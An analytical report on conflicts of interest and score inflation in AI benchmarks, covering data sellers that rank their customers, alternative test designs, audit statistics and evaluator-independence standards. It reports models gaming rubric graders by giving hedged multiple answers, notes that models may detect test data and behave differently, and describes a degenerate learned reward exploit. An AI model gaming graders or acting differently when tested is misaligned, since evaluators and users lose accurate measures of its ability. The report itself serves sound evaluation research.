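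### Mercor's benchmark: from 24% to 84%

Mercor's APEX-Agents raises a different suspicion, because Mercor sells training data to the companies whose models it ranks. The January 2026 version has 480 tasks that a banker, consultant or lawyer might do, set in 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each. One task is to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in the annual accounts. An AI model passes a task only if it meets every criterion in the rubric, which has about four on average.

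Scores have risen quickly:

| Date | Version | Best model | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1.0, 480 tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% |
| September 2026 | 1.1, 240 tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |
| November 2026 or later | presumably 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% |

The last figure is from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, an undated page that lists Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

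The January score was a low starting point, partly by design. *APEX-Agents* reports that the experts could try tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response. Those three models scored 18.3% or 18.4%. The two leaders, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, were not among the models the experts had tested tasks on. Newer models may have been better, but tasks built to defeat particular models also tend to be easier for later models.

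Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge model in January, so it graded its own winning entry. Mercor acknowledged the risk and compared the judge's decisions with those of human experts. The judge wrongly passed Gemini 3 Flash's own work on one of 84 criteria. That is reassuring, though 84 criteria are too few to rule out a small bias.

Scores on the second version aren't comparable with scores on the first. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) say in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that better task descriptions raised scores overall. If Mercor didn't change the test again, the cleanest comparison is therefore between September and November, when the record rose by almost 16 points.

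### Models that gave several answers

In July Mercor found that models were raising their scores by hedging, which it calls scattergunning. Its rubrics covered only whether an answer included the right information. For example, a task might require converting a hotel bill at the exchange rate of either the booking date or the travel date. A model that picks one at random passes half the time, but one that reports both totals always passes, even though an accountant would send that claim back.

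Bennett and colleagues had experts rewrite tasks so that each had one correct answer, told models not to hedge, and brought in a new judge that gives hedged answers no credit. Under the new judge, some older models' scores fell by more than 20% despite the instruction not to hedge. Mercor had also removed or withheld the scores of models that hedged, so it didn't protect its customers' results in this case.

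Hedging is a clear example of models scoring higher on APEX than their ability warrants, but it isn't clear where they learned it. Reinforcement learning would encourage hedging if the rubric only checked that the right answer was present. Mercor's training tasks may encourage it if their rubrics resemble the benchmark's, and other sellers' tasks may too. The discovery also casts some doubt on earlier results, such as Mercor's announcement in June that training had raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 5% to 25%. The old grader was presumably still in use then, so part of the gain could have come from hedged answers.

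Version 1.1 rewards a different habit, searching the simulated company's emails and messages. These often contain the information that makes a task unambiguous, as they might in a real office. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched them in 93.1% of its attempts, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%, although the instructions mentioned them. When Kimi K3 did search, its pass rate was almost 30 points higher on the same tasks. A model trained in Mercor's environments might learn to search emails and messages first, which would also help it at work if its users keep their preferences there.

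### Has APEX risen faster than other tests?

If Mercor's training data had given its customers a large advantage, we might expect scores on its benchmark, APEX-Agents, to rise faster than scores on other benchmarks. Because the tests start from very different levels, odds (successes per failure) give a fairer comparison than percentage points. On APEX-Agents, the best model's odds rose from 0.32 to 5.3 between January and November, about 17-fold. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, the best score rose from 4.2% to 41.3% between February and November, a 16-fold rise in odds. On First Proof, the odds rose between six- and ninefold in four months.

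By this crude measure, the rise on APEX isn't unusual. Part of that rise came from the new version of APEX, which made scores higher, but a better test set-up also raised scores on the Remote Labor Index. Scale AI was involved in the index, so it isn't fully independent either. First Proof is independent of the data business, but it tests mathematics, not office work. An office-work test by an organisation that sells neither data nor models would be a better comparison.

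The rankings aren't much help in judging whether Mercor's benchmarks favour its customers, because those customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models hold most of the top places. One result counts against crude favouritism. Mercor made Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, a test of engineering work, in partnership with Google, but Google's best model is fourth with 40.6%, behind two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

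### Mercor's additions to other people's tests

On the page with the APEX rankings, Mercor also advertises more than 50,000 expert-written tasks "ready to train on today." Mercor says in the page's FAQ that it keeps the full set of test tasks private so that models can't train on it. But it released APEX-Agents in full in January, and the new version is also available for download.

Mercor has written extra tasks for well-known benchmarks by other organisations and publishes models' scores on both. For OpenAI's GDPval, it added 132 tasks. The five best models on them scored:

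| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 76.4% | −9.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.5% | 70.9% | −15.6 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 87.0% | 70.0% | −17.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 68.7% | −17.9 |

(Mercor's scores must cover only the new tasks. On some of its extended benchmarks, the difference is too big to have come from adding a few tasks to the originals.)

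Models may do worse on the new tasks because developers have trained for the original GDPval, or because Mercor's tasks are harder. The second explanation is possible because Mercor didn't keep the difficulty constant on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5.6 Terra scored 44.9% on the original questions and 70.7% on Mercor's. The drops on GDPval are also useful to Mercor, because they show developers a weakness on GDPval-style tasks and Mercor offers GDPval-style training data.

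In principle, tables like this could show a seller's influence, because a model's score should drop less on Mercor's questions if its developer had bought Mercor's tasks. Gemini 4 Argon's score dropped the least, but with 132 tasks, each new score has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points. Gemini models also do well on many other tests of office work. Unless we know which developers bought which tasks, a small drop could just as well mean that a model is good at unfamiliar tasks.

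### Surge's criticism and its own benchmark

Nick Heiner of Surge, a competitor of Mercor, criticised APEX in the talk where he also priced a hypothetical coding benchmark. He reported finding files that contradict the rubric, so a model that follows them correctly loses points. He also reported placeholder values, and dates and places that don't exist. A model can detect from obviously artificial data that it is being tested, and may then behave differently than it would at work. Heiner gave examples but no count of the faulty tasks, so we can't tell how much they affect the scores.

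Mercor has not answered Heiner directly. Its own checks had already found minor problems in 10% of 96 tasks from the January version, which experts did from scratch without having written or reviewed them. Bennett and colleagues later admitted that some tasks could have been more specific, and cut the benchmark to 80 tasks per profession after three rounds of review. The review was meant to ensure that each task had one correct answer. It should therefore have removed many contradictions of the kind Heiner described, though that doesn't show that Heiner prompted it.

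Surge has the same conflict of interest as Mercor. It sells training data and publishes Hemingway-bench, a ranking of models by the quality of their writing. Professional writers compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. Heiner thinks neither programs nor judge models have good enough taste for this, which is a reasonable argument for paying people to do the judging.

Hiding the models' names stops writers from deliberately favouring a customer. But if the same pool of writers also produces Surge's training examples, the shared taste that Bansal and Maini simulated could still lead them to prefer models trained on those examples. A large and varied pool would weaken the effect, and Heiner describes a workforce of thousands that includes poets, journalists and technical writers. Surge could measure the effect by having writers who have never worked on its training data repeat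 some of the comparisons.

### Scale AI's leaderboards

Scale AI has ranked models on its SEAL leaderboards, using private questions and the help of human experts, while selling training data to some of the companies that made those models. Bansal and Maini raised this conflict of interest but said they had not seen it affect the rankings.

This observation is only partly reassuring, because the effect would be hard to see. Detecting it would require a second leaderboard with similar questions and different experts. If Scale's customers were also the strongest developers, they would be at the top of both leaderboards.

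Scale lost several of its other customers after Meta's takeover, which allows a rough test. If Scale's data gave a strong advantage on Scale's tests, Meta's models should have taken the lead on them. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 leads on Scale's SWE-Atlas-QnA, with 56.5% in Mercor's tests, but it is only 3 points ahead of DeepSeek's model, well within the margin of error. Muse Wonder also leads on DeepSWE, which is Datacurve's benchmark rather than Scale's. On the Remote Labor Index, the three best models in November were from Anthropic and OpenAI. These results give little reason to think that Meta has gained from its stake in Scale.

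### Which data would decide?

OpenAI had an advantage in presenting o3, since only it could run FrontierMath in-house and choose the conditions. Mercor's published training runs show that training on tasks like those in APEX-Agents raises scores on that benchmark, at least for models with downloadable weights. None of the cases shows that a leading commercial model scored higher because of its developer's deal with a funder or data seller. For FrontierMath training, Hemingway-bench, the SEAL leaderboards and the top scores on APEX, the evidence shows only an opportunity to gain.

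Epoch could probably settle much of the FrontierMath question with data it already has, by publishing rival models' results on the same two groups of problems and checking which models reproduced wrong official answers.

For the data sellers, the records of who bought what are in confidential contracts. With those records, an outsider could compare developers' gains on the seller's test with their gains on somebody else's, a comparison that is also missing for SWE-bench Pro. Suppose buyers gained 30 points on the seller's test and 12 on the outside one, while other developers gained 20 and 12. The extra 10 points would probably come from buying the data, but this wouldn't be certain, because developers choose what to buy, and a company that spends heavily on accounting tasks is probably working on accounting in other ways too. A seller could provide much stronger evidence by randomly choosing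 which types of task to offer first, then checking whether buyers improved most on those types.

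## Which test designs can separate measurement from supply?

Outsiders can't see which training tasks a developer has bought, but they can choose how to test its models. Six designs deal with the four causes of inflated scores to different degrees:

| Design | Contamination | Training on the test task | Shared judging taste | Picking the luckiest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout set kept by a third party | Stops it while the set stays secret | May discourage it | No effect | Stops it if developers get one try |
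| Tasks newer than the training data | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the developer chose its version earlier |
| Graders unconnected with training | No effect | No effect | Reduces it | No effect |
| Second test from a different production process | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it if the graders differ too | Exposes it |
| Check against real outcomes | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it |
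| Same preparation for every model | No effect | Evens it out | Evens it out if the practice reflects the same taste | No effect |

### Secret tasks and new tasks

A holdout set works best when its keeper sells no training data and runs the tests itself, as Epoch AI does with part of FrontierMath. Outsiders need such sets because they can't check for contamination directly. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most models have no public figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that only someone with the training data can measure it.

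The questions are most exposed during the test. Commercial models usually run on their developers' computers, so the evaluator has to send every question to the developer, who could record it. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that this makes secrecy harder to keep than in school exams, where candidates have limited memories. A holdout set therefore becomes less reliable the more it is used, even if its keeper never leaks anything.

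*Benchmarking is Broken* proposes a stricter arrangement called PeerBench, which is currently a prototype. Every model runs in the same sealed environment, which keeps signed logs. Question writers record a digital fingerprint of their questions and answers in advance, so that others can detect any later changes. After each round, the organisers retire some of the questions and may publish them. Publication reduces one of the main drawbacks of secrecy, that outsiders can't look for faulty tasks. The arrangement depends on developers agreeing to run their models in somebody else's environment.

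The other way to prevent memorisation is to use tasks written after the model's training ended, as LiveBench does by updating its tasks monthly. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming site Codeforces, and none out of ten recent ones.

A regularly updated test needs somebody to keep writing and installing new tasks. HELM, a large set of tests from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Scores from different months are also hard to compare, because the new tasks may be harder. New tasks also don't prevent training on the test task.

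### Hidden questions and a published design

In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues distinguish a benchmark's content from its design. The content is the questions, the answers and the rules that turn a model's output into a score. The design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure, with the evidence that it does. They recommend keeping the content secret and publishing the design, and compare five tests:

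| Test | Organiser | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | College Board | Secret | Published specifications and validation studies |
| Face recognition tests | NIST, a US government institute | Secret, often even after the test | Published protocols and detailed reports |
| SEAL | Scale AI | Secret | Broad categories public, details hidden |
| Chatbot Arena | LMSYS, now Arena | New questions from visitors, known ranking formula | Open logs and ranking method |
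| HELM | Stanford | Public, except some medical material | Fully documented |

The SAT, an American college admission test, comes close to what they recommend. The College Board publishes studies of how well SAT scores predict students' later college grades, including for different demographic groups. Truong and colleagues describe no comparable study for the AI leaderboards. An equivalent study for APEX-Agents would compare models' scores with how useful bankers and lawyers found the same models at work.

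The paper is inconsistent about grading rules. It counts them as content, which should stay secret, but also lists scoring criteria among the things to publish. This matters for coupling because a seller's taste enters the benchmark through the grading rules. If the rules stay secret, developers can't train towards them, but outsiders can't see that they reward bullet points. An evaluator could address this by publishing the grading rules of retired tasks.

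A data seller could follow the recommendation completely and still sell training tasks that resemble its test. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that Scale AI's training data may share patterns with its SEAL tests. NIST avoids this problem because it has no commercial stake in the results, not because of what it publishes.

### How random selection changes a developer's plans

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong and colleagues work out when secrecy would lead a developer to train more broadly. In their model, the evaluator announces how it will choose tasks, the developer builds its model, and the evaluator then draws the tasks and publishes the score. If the evaluator commits to a fixed list, the developer gains nothing by working on anything else. If the evaluator draws one task at random from a hidden pool, the developer does best by maximising its average score over the tasks it thinks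 might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each is.

The office example shows how much depends on these expectations. The developer can buy the seller's training set, which mainly improves complete claims (type A), or train more broadly on incomplete claims (B) and policy questions (C). Its expected scores are:

| Mix the developer expects (A/B/C) | Seller's training set | Broader training |
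|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10, the seller's usual mix | 70.2 | 52.4 |
| Equal thirds | 57.3 | 55.3 |
| 20/40/40, the office's real mix | 52.8 | 56.4 |

A developer will choose the broader training only if it expects a mix close to the office's real one. A developer that doesn't know the mix and assumes equal thirds will still buy the seller's set.

The paper's main result puts a limit on the usefulness lost in this way:

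loss ≤ 4 × B × TV

Here B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. TV measures the error in the developer's expectations, and equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the expected and real shares. If the developer knows the real mix and expects the test to reflect it, TV is 0 and no usefulness is lost. If it expects the seller's mix, TV is ½ × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.5. With scores between 0 and 1, B can be as high as 1. The limit is then 2, which guarantees nothing because usefulness can't fall by more than 1. When B is 1, the result guarantees something only if TV is below 0.25.

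The result also assumes that the developer weighs probabilities correctly and cares only about its average score. Truong and colleagues admit that developers' beliefs can't always be measured. Coupling makes the problem worse, because a developer that has bought a seller's training tasks has a good idea of what the seller's hidden test contains.

A score from a single task is also far too noisy for a leaderboard. Drawing k tasks divides the variance by about k, but it shows the developer k tasks in every round, and over many rounds the developer learns the mix. The evaluator can counter this by changing the mix as it goes. If it renews a share ρ of the mix each round and N tasks exist, the limit on the harm from this learning levels off at

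k / (ρN + k)

of its maximum. With 1,000 tasks in existence and 20 shown per round, that is 29% if the evaluator renews 5% of the mix each round and 9% if it renews 20%. Without renewal, it keeps rising towards the maximum.

The new tasks have to fill gaps in the old mix, so new questions of the same kind aren't enough. In the paper's model, the evaluator finds the gaps through users' complaints, which are more likely when a failure is serious. If office staff complained about wrong answers to policy questions, the evaluator would add more type C tasks.

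Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on 48 models' results on 13,542 MMLU-Pro questions. They statistically reduced these results to eight underlying skills, and a simulated developer divided a fixed capacity among those skills. The evaluator knew only the 90 tasks, from a pool of 400, that needed none of four hidden skills. When the evaluator announced its tasks, the developer's model stayed well below the greatest possible usefulness, however many tasks it announced. When the evaluator drew tasks at random, the model came close to that maximum if the developer knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks to practise on.

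Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing when the evaluator didn't renew the mix, and it grew faster when the evaluator showed more tasks. With renewal, the loss peaked and then fell. Results were worst when the evaluator showed many tasks and renewed few, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks. A formula for the ideal number of tasks per round matched the simulation less well. It gave about 10 in a setting where the simulation's best value was 3, and about 12 in another where the best value was 34, although many values did almost as well in the second setting.

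The simulated developer behaved as the theory assumes, so the experiment can't show whether real developers would respond to random selection by training more broadly.

### Other graders, other tests and real outcomes

When the test and the training data reflect the same judging taste, the most direct remedy is to replace the graders. Ideally, the new graders have never worked on the seller's training data and use their own standards, as the software maintainers in METR's study did when they decided which patches to accept. Graders who apply the seller's rubric will reproduce much of the seller's taste. Replacing the graders takes up experts' time whenever somebody tests a model.

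A second test can expose all four causes if its makers use different people, sources and graders. Having a different company make the test isn't enough if both companies hire the same accountants or copy the same websites.

Two tests can rank models in nearly the same order even when a few models have an advantage on one of them. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) compares 107 models' results on two tests of knowledge about Taiwan, one made of professional exams and the other about everyday life. The rankings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. But the seven models that developers had adapted for Taiwan ranked on average 6.9 places higher on the everyday test than on the exams, while the other 100 ranked on average half a place lower. The median gain among the seven was only three places, so a few of them must have gained far more. The buyers of one seller's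 data might also be a small group, so an evaluator would have to check their models' results separately.

Comparing scores with real outcomes separates measurement from supply more fully, because no data seller writes the outcomes. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models predict the effects of changes in a company, compared its ranking of 12 models with their success at forecasting real changes. The correlation was 0.92, and the benchmark identified the better forecaster in 89% of pairs, compared with 67% for ranking by price and 60% for the LMArena leaderboard. The LMArena comparison was added after the results were seen and covers only 11 of the models.

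This result is promising, but the sample is small. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and leaving out two changes at American banks lowers the correlation to 0.73. Real outcomes are scarce and slow, so an evaluator can use them to check a benchmark occasionally but not to score every new model. They also show only whether the ranking is right, because all 12 models could have scored too high by the same amount without affecting the correlation.

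### Giving every model the same preparation

Because developers train their models for tests, equal preparation gives every model the same training just before the test. Zhang and colleagues call this train-before-test. They compared 61 models by training 1,464 separate versions, using up to 50,000 practice questions per benchmark. After this practice, the models' rankings agreed much better across benchmarks, with improvement in 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average Kendall's τ for NQ-Open, a question-answering test that had been an outlier, rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

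To check whether the training had created this agreement or revealed it, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text before the extra training. For base models, rankings on this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after the training (0.78), so the training probably revealed differences that already existed. For models with chatbot training, the agreement was only 0.51.

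Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, compares ordinary testing to an exam for which only some students have taken the right courses. Giving every model the same preparation before the test measures how much each can achieve with it. On a data seller's benchmark, this would remove most of the advantage of having bought practice tasks. Models could still benefit from memorised answers, and all of them would still be tested on the seller's mix of work, so the method improves rankings more than scores.

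Giving a model practice before the test also takes much longer. Wang and Heckel found that an ordinary GSM8K test of a small Qwen model took 19 minutes, and the practice added about ten hours, making the whole process 32 times as long. In another of their experiments, the choice of practice data changed one model's accuracy on a maths test by more than 16 points.

The paper's own method needs only one solved example, but it took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test. Its majority-vote rewards also don't suit programming tasks and can fail badly. On a medical test without the solved example, for example, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers.

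The biggest obstacle is that outsiders can't freely train closed models. All 61 models in the comparison had downloadable weights and no more than 14 billion parameters, whereas the leading commercial models are closed. Zhang and colleagues say some commercial providers don't easily allow such training, and they blame the providers for this. They also recommend that benchmark makers publish practice questions, but a data seller that did so would be giving away some of what it now sells.

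### Attacking a benchmark before release

Developers will look for the simplest way to raise a score, so Goel recommends that benchmark makers look for it first. They can try to raise scores on a draft by rewriting the prompts, improving the software around a model or training small models on similar tasks. They can then read the improved model's attempts to see what it learned. They can also give the draft to a coding agent and ask it for shortcuts. Goel did this with Codex on a current project, and the results led the team to rethink the whole evaluation.

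Goel suggests imagining a model that has trained on similar tasks until it scores 90%, and asking what it still couldn't do. For multiple-choice tests, Goel and colleagues turned this into a measurement by training a very simple classifier on the answer options alone. Any score above chance comes from a shortcut, usually because the test makers added the wrong options artificially and the right one stands out. GPQA used the same strategy to remove faulty questions.

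A trial like this on the expense-claim benchmark would probably have produced a model that flags every line of every claim, and the accountant could then have added a penalty for false flags. A trial on APEX-Agents might also have revealed the hedged answers that Mercor discovered six months after publishing the benchmark. Training small models is fairly cheap, so cost isn't a good reason to skip the trial.

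The method finds shortcuts, but no trial finds all of them, and the method doesn't prevent contamination or training on the test task. A data seller that runs the trial also learns which training tasks raise the benchmark score fastest, and can then offer those tasks to its customers.

### An audit with numbers

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a developer's new model owes part of its score to training tasks from the company that runs the benchmark. The evaluator tests the developer's old and new models on that benchmark and on an independent test of similar work:

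| Test | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's benchmark | 42% | 57% | 15 points |
| Independent test | 45% | 55% | 10 points |

The gap between the gains is 5 points, but it could be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of a score as p(1 − p)/n, where p is the success rate and n the number of tasks. Near 50%, this is 0.25/n. The gap combines four scores. An evaluator that has only the four averages has to treat them as independent, so their variances add up:

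standard error of the gap = √(4 × 0.25 / n) = 1/√n

For 5 points to equal two standard errors, 1/√n has to be 0.025, so each test needs 1,600 tasks.

The evaluator can halve this number of tasks by giving both models the same tasks and comparing their results on each one. A hard task tends to lower both models' scores, so it affects the gain less. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is usually about p(1 − p)/n, half the variance for independent scores. The standard error of the gap then falls to √(2 × 0.25 / n), and 800 tasks per test are enough.

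Repeating each task reduces the number further, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On a maths benchmark, Wang found that this variation typically produced more than twice as large a standard error as the choice of questions did. If it is exactly twice as large, it accounts for four fifths of the variance, and averaging four attempts per task cuts the total variance to two fifths:

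| What the evaluator compares | Tasks per test | Attempts per model on each test |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores only | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Results on the same tasks | 800 | 800 |
| Results on the same tasks, averaged over four attempts | 320 | 1,280 |

Repetition therefore saves money when tasks are expensive to write and models are cheap to run.

These numbers are minimums. If the true gap is 5 points, the measured gap will reach two standard errors only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the evaluator needs about twice as many tasks, or nearly 1,600 with pairing. Related tasks also add less information than unrelated ones. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage was three times as large as the simple formula gave. Tasks that share a simulated company could have the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition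 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true error is double the calculated one, the evaluator needs four times as many tasks.

Leaderboard readers seldom see such calculations. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for them, re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

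Current benchmarks are big enough to detect only large effects. APEX-Agents 1.1 and the Remote Labor Index have 240 tasks each, and a paired audit with 240 tasks per test can detect a gap of about 9 points or more. Detecting a gap of 17.4 points, as in the office example, would take only about 66 tasks per test.

### What else could cause the gap?

Even a statistically significant gap between the gains on two tests doesn't prove that coupling caused it, because the tests may differ in difficulty. If a new model triples the odds of success on both tests, the score might rise from 50% to 75% on one and from 10% to 25% on the other. The gains differ by 10 points, although the odds improved equally on both tests.

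Task selection can distort the gap in either direction. If the seller kept mainly tasks that the old model had failed, its benchmark exaggerates the new model's gain, as in Goel's example of filtered questions. If the makers of the independent test did this, their test exaggerates the gain, which could hide a real advantage on the seller's benchmark.

The tests may also cover different subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes simulations that drew sets of 1,000 questions in different mixes. The mix changed models' scores and sometimes reversed the ranking of two models.

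Scoring rules can matter as much as content. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines two cybersecurity benchmarks in which models rate software vulnerabilities and identify attackers. Their rankings of the same ten models were only weakly correlated, with a Kendall's τ of 0.29 for vulnerabilities and 0.24 for attackers. The benchmarks had incompatible rules for reading answers and handling alternative names. An auditor who found such a disagreement between a seller's test and an independent one might blame the seller even if the scoring rules were the cause.

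The evaluator can rule out some of these explanations by comparing developers who bought the seller's tasks with developers who didn't. This works best if the developers' old models had similar scores. But the comparison roughly doubles the variance, so the paired audit again needs 1,600 tasks per test instead of 800.

Neither version of the audit can detect a weakness in work that both tests leave out. If the independent test's makers also find policy questions too expensive to grade, neither test will include the office's type C tasks. The audit could then show no gap even if the new model answers those questions as badly as the old one did.

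## Do rules on independence keep evaluators honest?

An audit of score gains can reveal an advantage only after a developer has trained on its supplier's tasks. Rules on independence apply earlier, by limiting who may run a test and what else they may sell. The four main kinds, from least to most demanding for a data seller, are disclosure of interests, separation between departments of one company, a ban on both running tests and selling training data, and assignment and payment of evaluators by a third party.

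### What each rule would require

A disclosure rule would require a seller of training data to state beside its leaderboard which ranked developers are its customers, what types of task they bought, and whether those tasks share authors, rubrics or simulated companies with the test. A developer that publishes its own benchmark, as OpenAI does with GDPval, would have to state whether its training teams can see the tasks and whether they use the scores to choose training data. The statement has to come with the first scores, whereas the news of OpenAI's role in FrontierMath came later.

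Readers can already learn that Mercor both ranks models and sells training data, but not which developers bought which data. A seller would probably resist publishing its sales records, because they would show competitors what each developer is working on, but it could give them to an auditor in confidence.

Disclosure can also backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When the estimators knew this, the advisers exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Readers of a leaderboard may likewise know about a conflict of interest without knowing how many points to subtract.

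A wall between testing and training data would require the seller to use different accountants, rubrics and simulated companies for each. Staff who analyse failed test attempts couldn't share their findings with those who write training data, so the seller couldn't use those findings to decide what data to produce. A developer would have to keep the staff who write its benchmark away from the teams that design rewards. In 2003 US regulators imposed similar walls on ten investment banks, whose analysts had recommended shares to the public while the banks sought business from the same companies. A wall can prevent leaks, but outsiders can't easily check whether it works, and the company still profits when scores rise after a sale.

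A ban would make a company that sells training data choose between selling it and running a benchmark. Mercor gets most of its revenue from model developers, so it would surely give up its leaderboard, and the benchmark would disappear unless someone else took it over. For developers, a ban could cover only public claims, since they have to test their own models during development. OpenAI could keep using GDPval internally but would leave the published scores to others.

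The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set a narrower ban for accounting. It forbids American auditors to sell bookkeeping, financial system design and several other services to companies whose accounts they audit. The act followed the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company that had also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large consulting fees. A similar rule for benchmarks would let Mercor rank only developers that buy nothing from it, which would exclude OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

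Under that Act, companies still choose and pay their auditors. The fourth remedy changes this by having developers pay into a fund that picks the evaluator, sets the fee and orders repeat checks. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a fund and suggests the Frontier Model Forum could start it. Leading developers founded that forum, so if it also picked the evaluators, the companies under assessment would still be jointly choosing them. A properly independent fund could hire a data seller as an evaluator, but the seller couldn't choose which models to test, and the fund could exclude it from testing its own customers' models.

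### What AEF-1 requires

The best-developed set of rules for AI evaluators is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that includes METR, RAND and SecureBio, published it in 2025. Evaluators adopt it voluntarily and fill in a checklist for each evaluation. The European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*.

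Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) quotes and criticises the standard's clauses on control, conflicts and employment. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, helped write the standard and explains how it applies the parts on funding and publication. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions on access.

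| Subject | Condition | What it would mean for a data seller that ranks its customers |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The company under evaluation has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator discloses shares that competitors hold in it | Customers can provide most of its revenue, unless that counts as control |
| Pay | The evaluator discloses relevant conflicts of interest. SecureBio therefore reports its funding and refuses any that depends on results | It would have to disclose its data sales |
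| Employment | The evaluator states whether its evaluation staff also work for the company or a direct competitor at the time | It could usually answer no |
| Access | At least open-ended questioning of the model and ideally access to its internal workings, with enough computing power and time | Little, if it tests models already on sale |
| Publication | The evaluator controls the methods, the analysis and the presentation of results. SecureBio lets developers request the removal of confidential information only | Little, since it already publishes its own rankings |

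None of these conditions mentions an evaluator that also sells training data. The general duty to disclose conflicts would cover such sales. The ban on financial control might apply to a seller that depends on one large customer, but the clause that Bak-Coleman quotes gives no threshold. Accountants who write expense claims for OpenAI's training and also grade OpenAI's model work for the seller in both jobs, so the seller could truthfully say that none of them works for OpenAI. AEF-1 would thus require a data seller to disclose its conflict but probably wouldn't stop it from ranking its customers.

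SecureBio lists stricter rules on training as additions to AEF-1. It forbids companies to train on any part of its tests, keeps some tasks entirely to itself, and reports only summary scores so that developers can't target particular tasks. These rules protect SecureBio's own questions but don't cover an evaluator that sells similar ones.

The AI Evaluator Forum took a stricter position in its September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access similar to its staff's. The signatories want them to have no "other significant commercial business" with leading AI companies, which would exclude Mercor, Surge and probably every other large data seller. But the letter is a call for action and covers only embedded evaluators, so a seller could keep publishing leaderboards without violating it.

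### Testing the criticisms against the standard

Bak-Coleman's first complaint is that the employment question covers only people who work for the company during the evaluation. It misses those who have just left, recently advised the company or are waiting for a job offer. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer no to the employment question, which supports the complaint. But Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures of this conflict, so the general duty to disclose conflicts seems to have worked even though the employment question missed this one.

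The AEF-1 checklist worked less well in another case. A researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention this. Other fields address the problem by setting a period within which past interests count as relevant. The journal PNAS, for example, uses the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could adopt such a period by changing one question. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also recommends regular staff rotation and cooling-off periods, which make evaluators wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed.

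The second gap is that AEF-1 rules out control by the company under evaluation but not by its rivals, whose shareholdings the evaluator only has to disclose. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire. OpenAI named it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it the year before. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Scale AI is a more serious case for benchmarks, because Meta took over much of the company. When Scale ranks OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, Meta is a competitor, so the clauses that Bak-Coleman quotes would only require Scale to disclose Meta's stake.

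The third set of objections concerns family and donors. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gave his shares in an AI company to his sister, and whose father invests in the company and funds the evaluation through a charity. No specific question in the checklist would reveal either tie. The general duty to disclose might, if the evaluator considered them relevant, but that leaves the decision to the person with the conflict. Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes a real version of the donor problem, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. METR's own policy has a broader test, which is whether publishing a conflict in full would materially reduce a reasonable outsider's trust in the assessment.

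The last objection, that evaluators may soften their findings to get access next time, is the hardest to answer with better-worded rules. Even if evaluators disclose that they depend on the company for access, they will still depend on it because the company owns the model.

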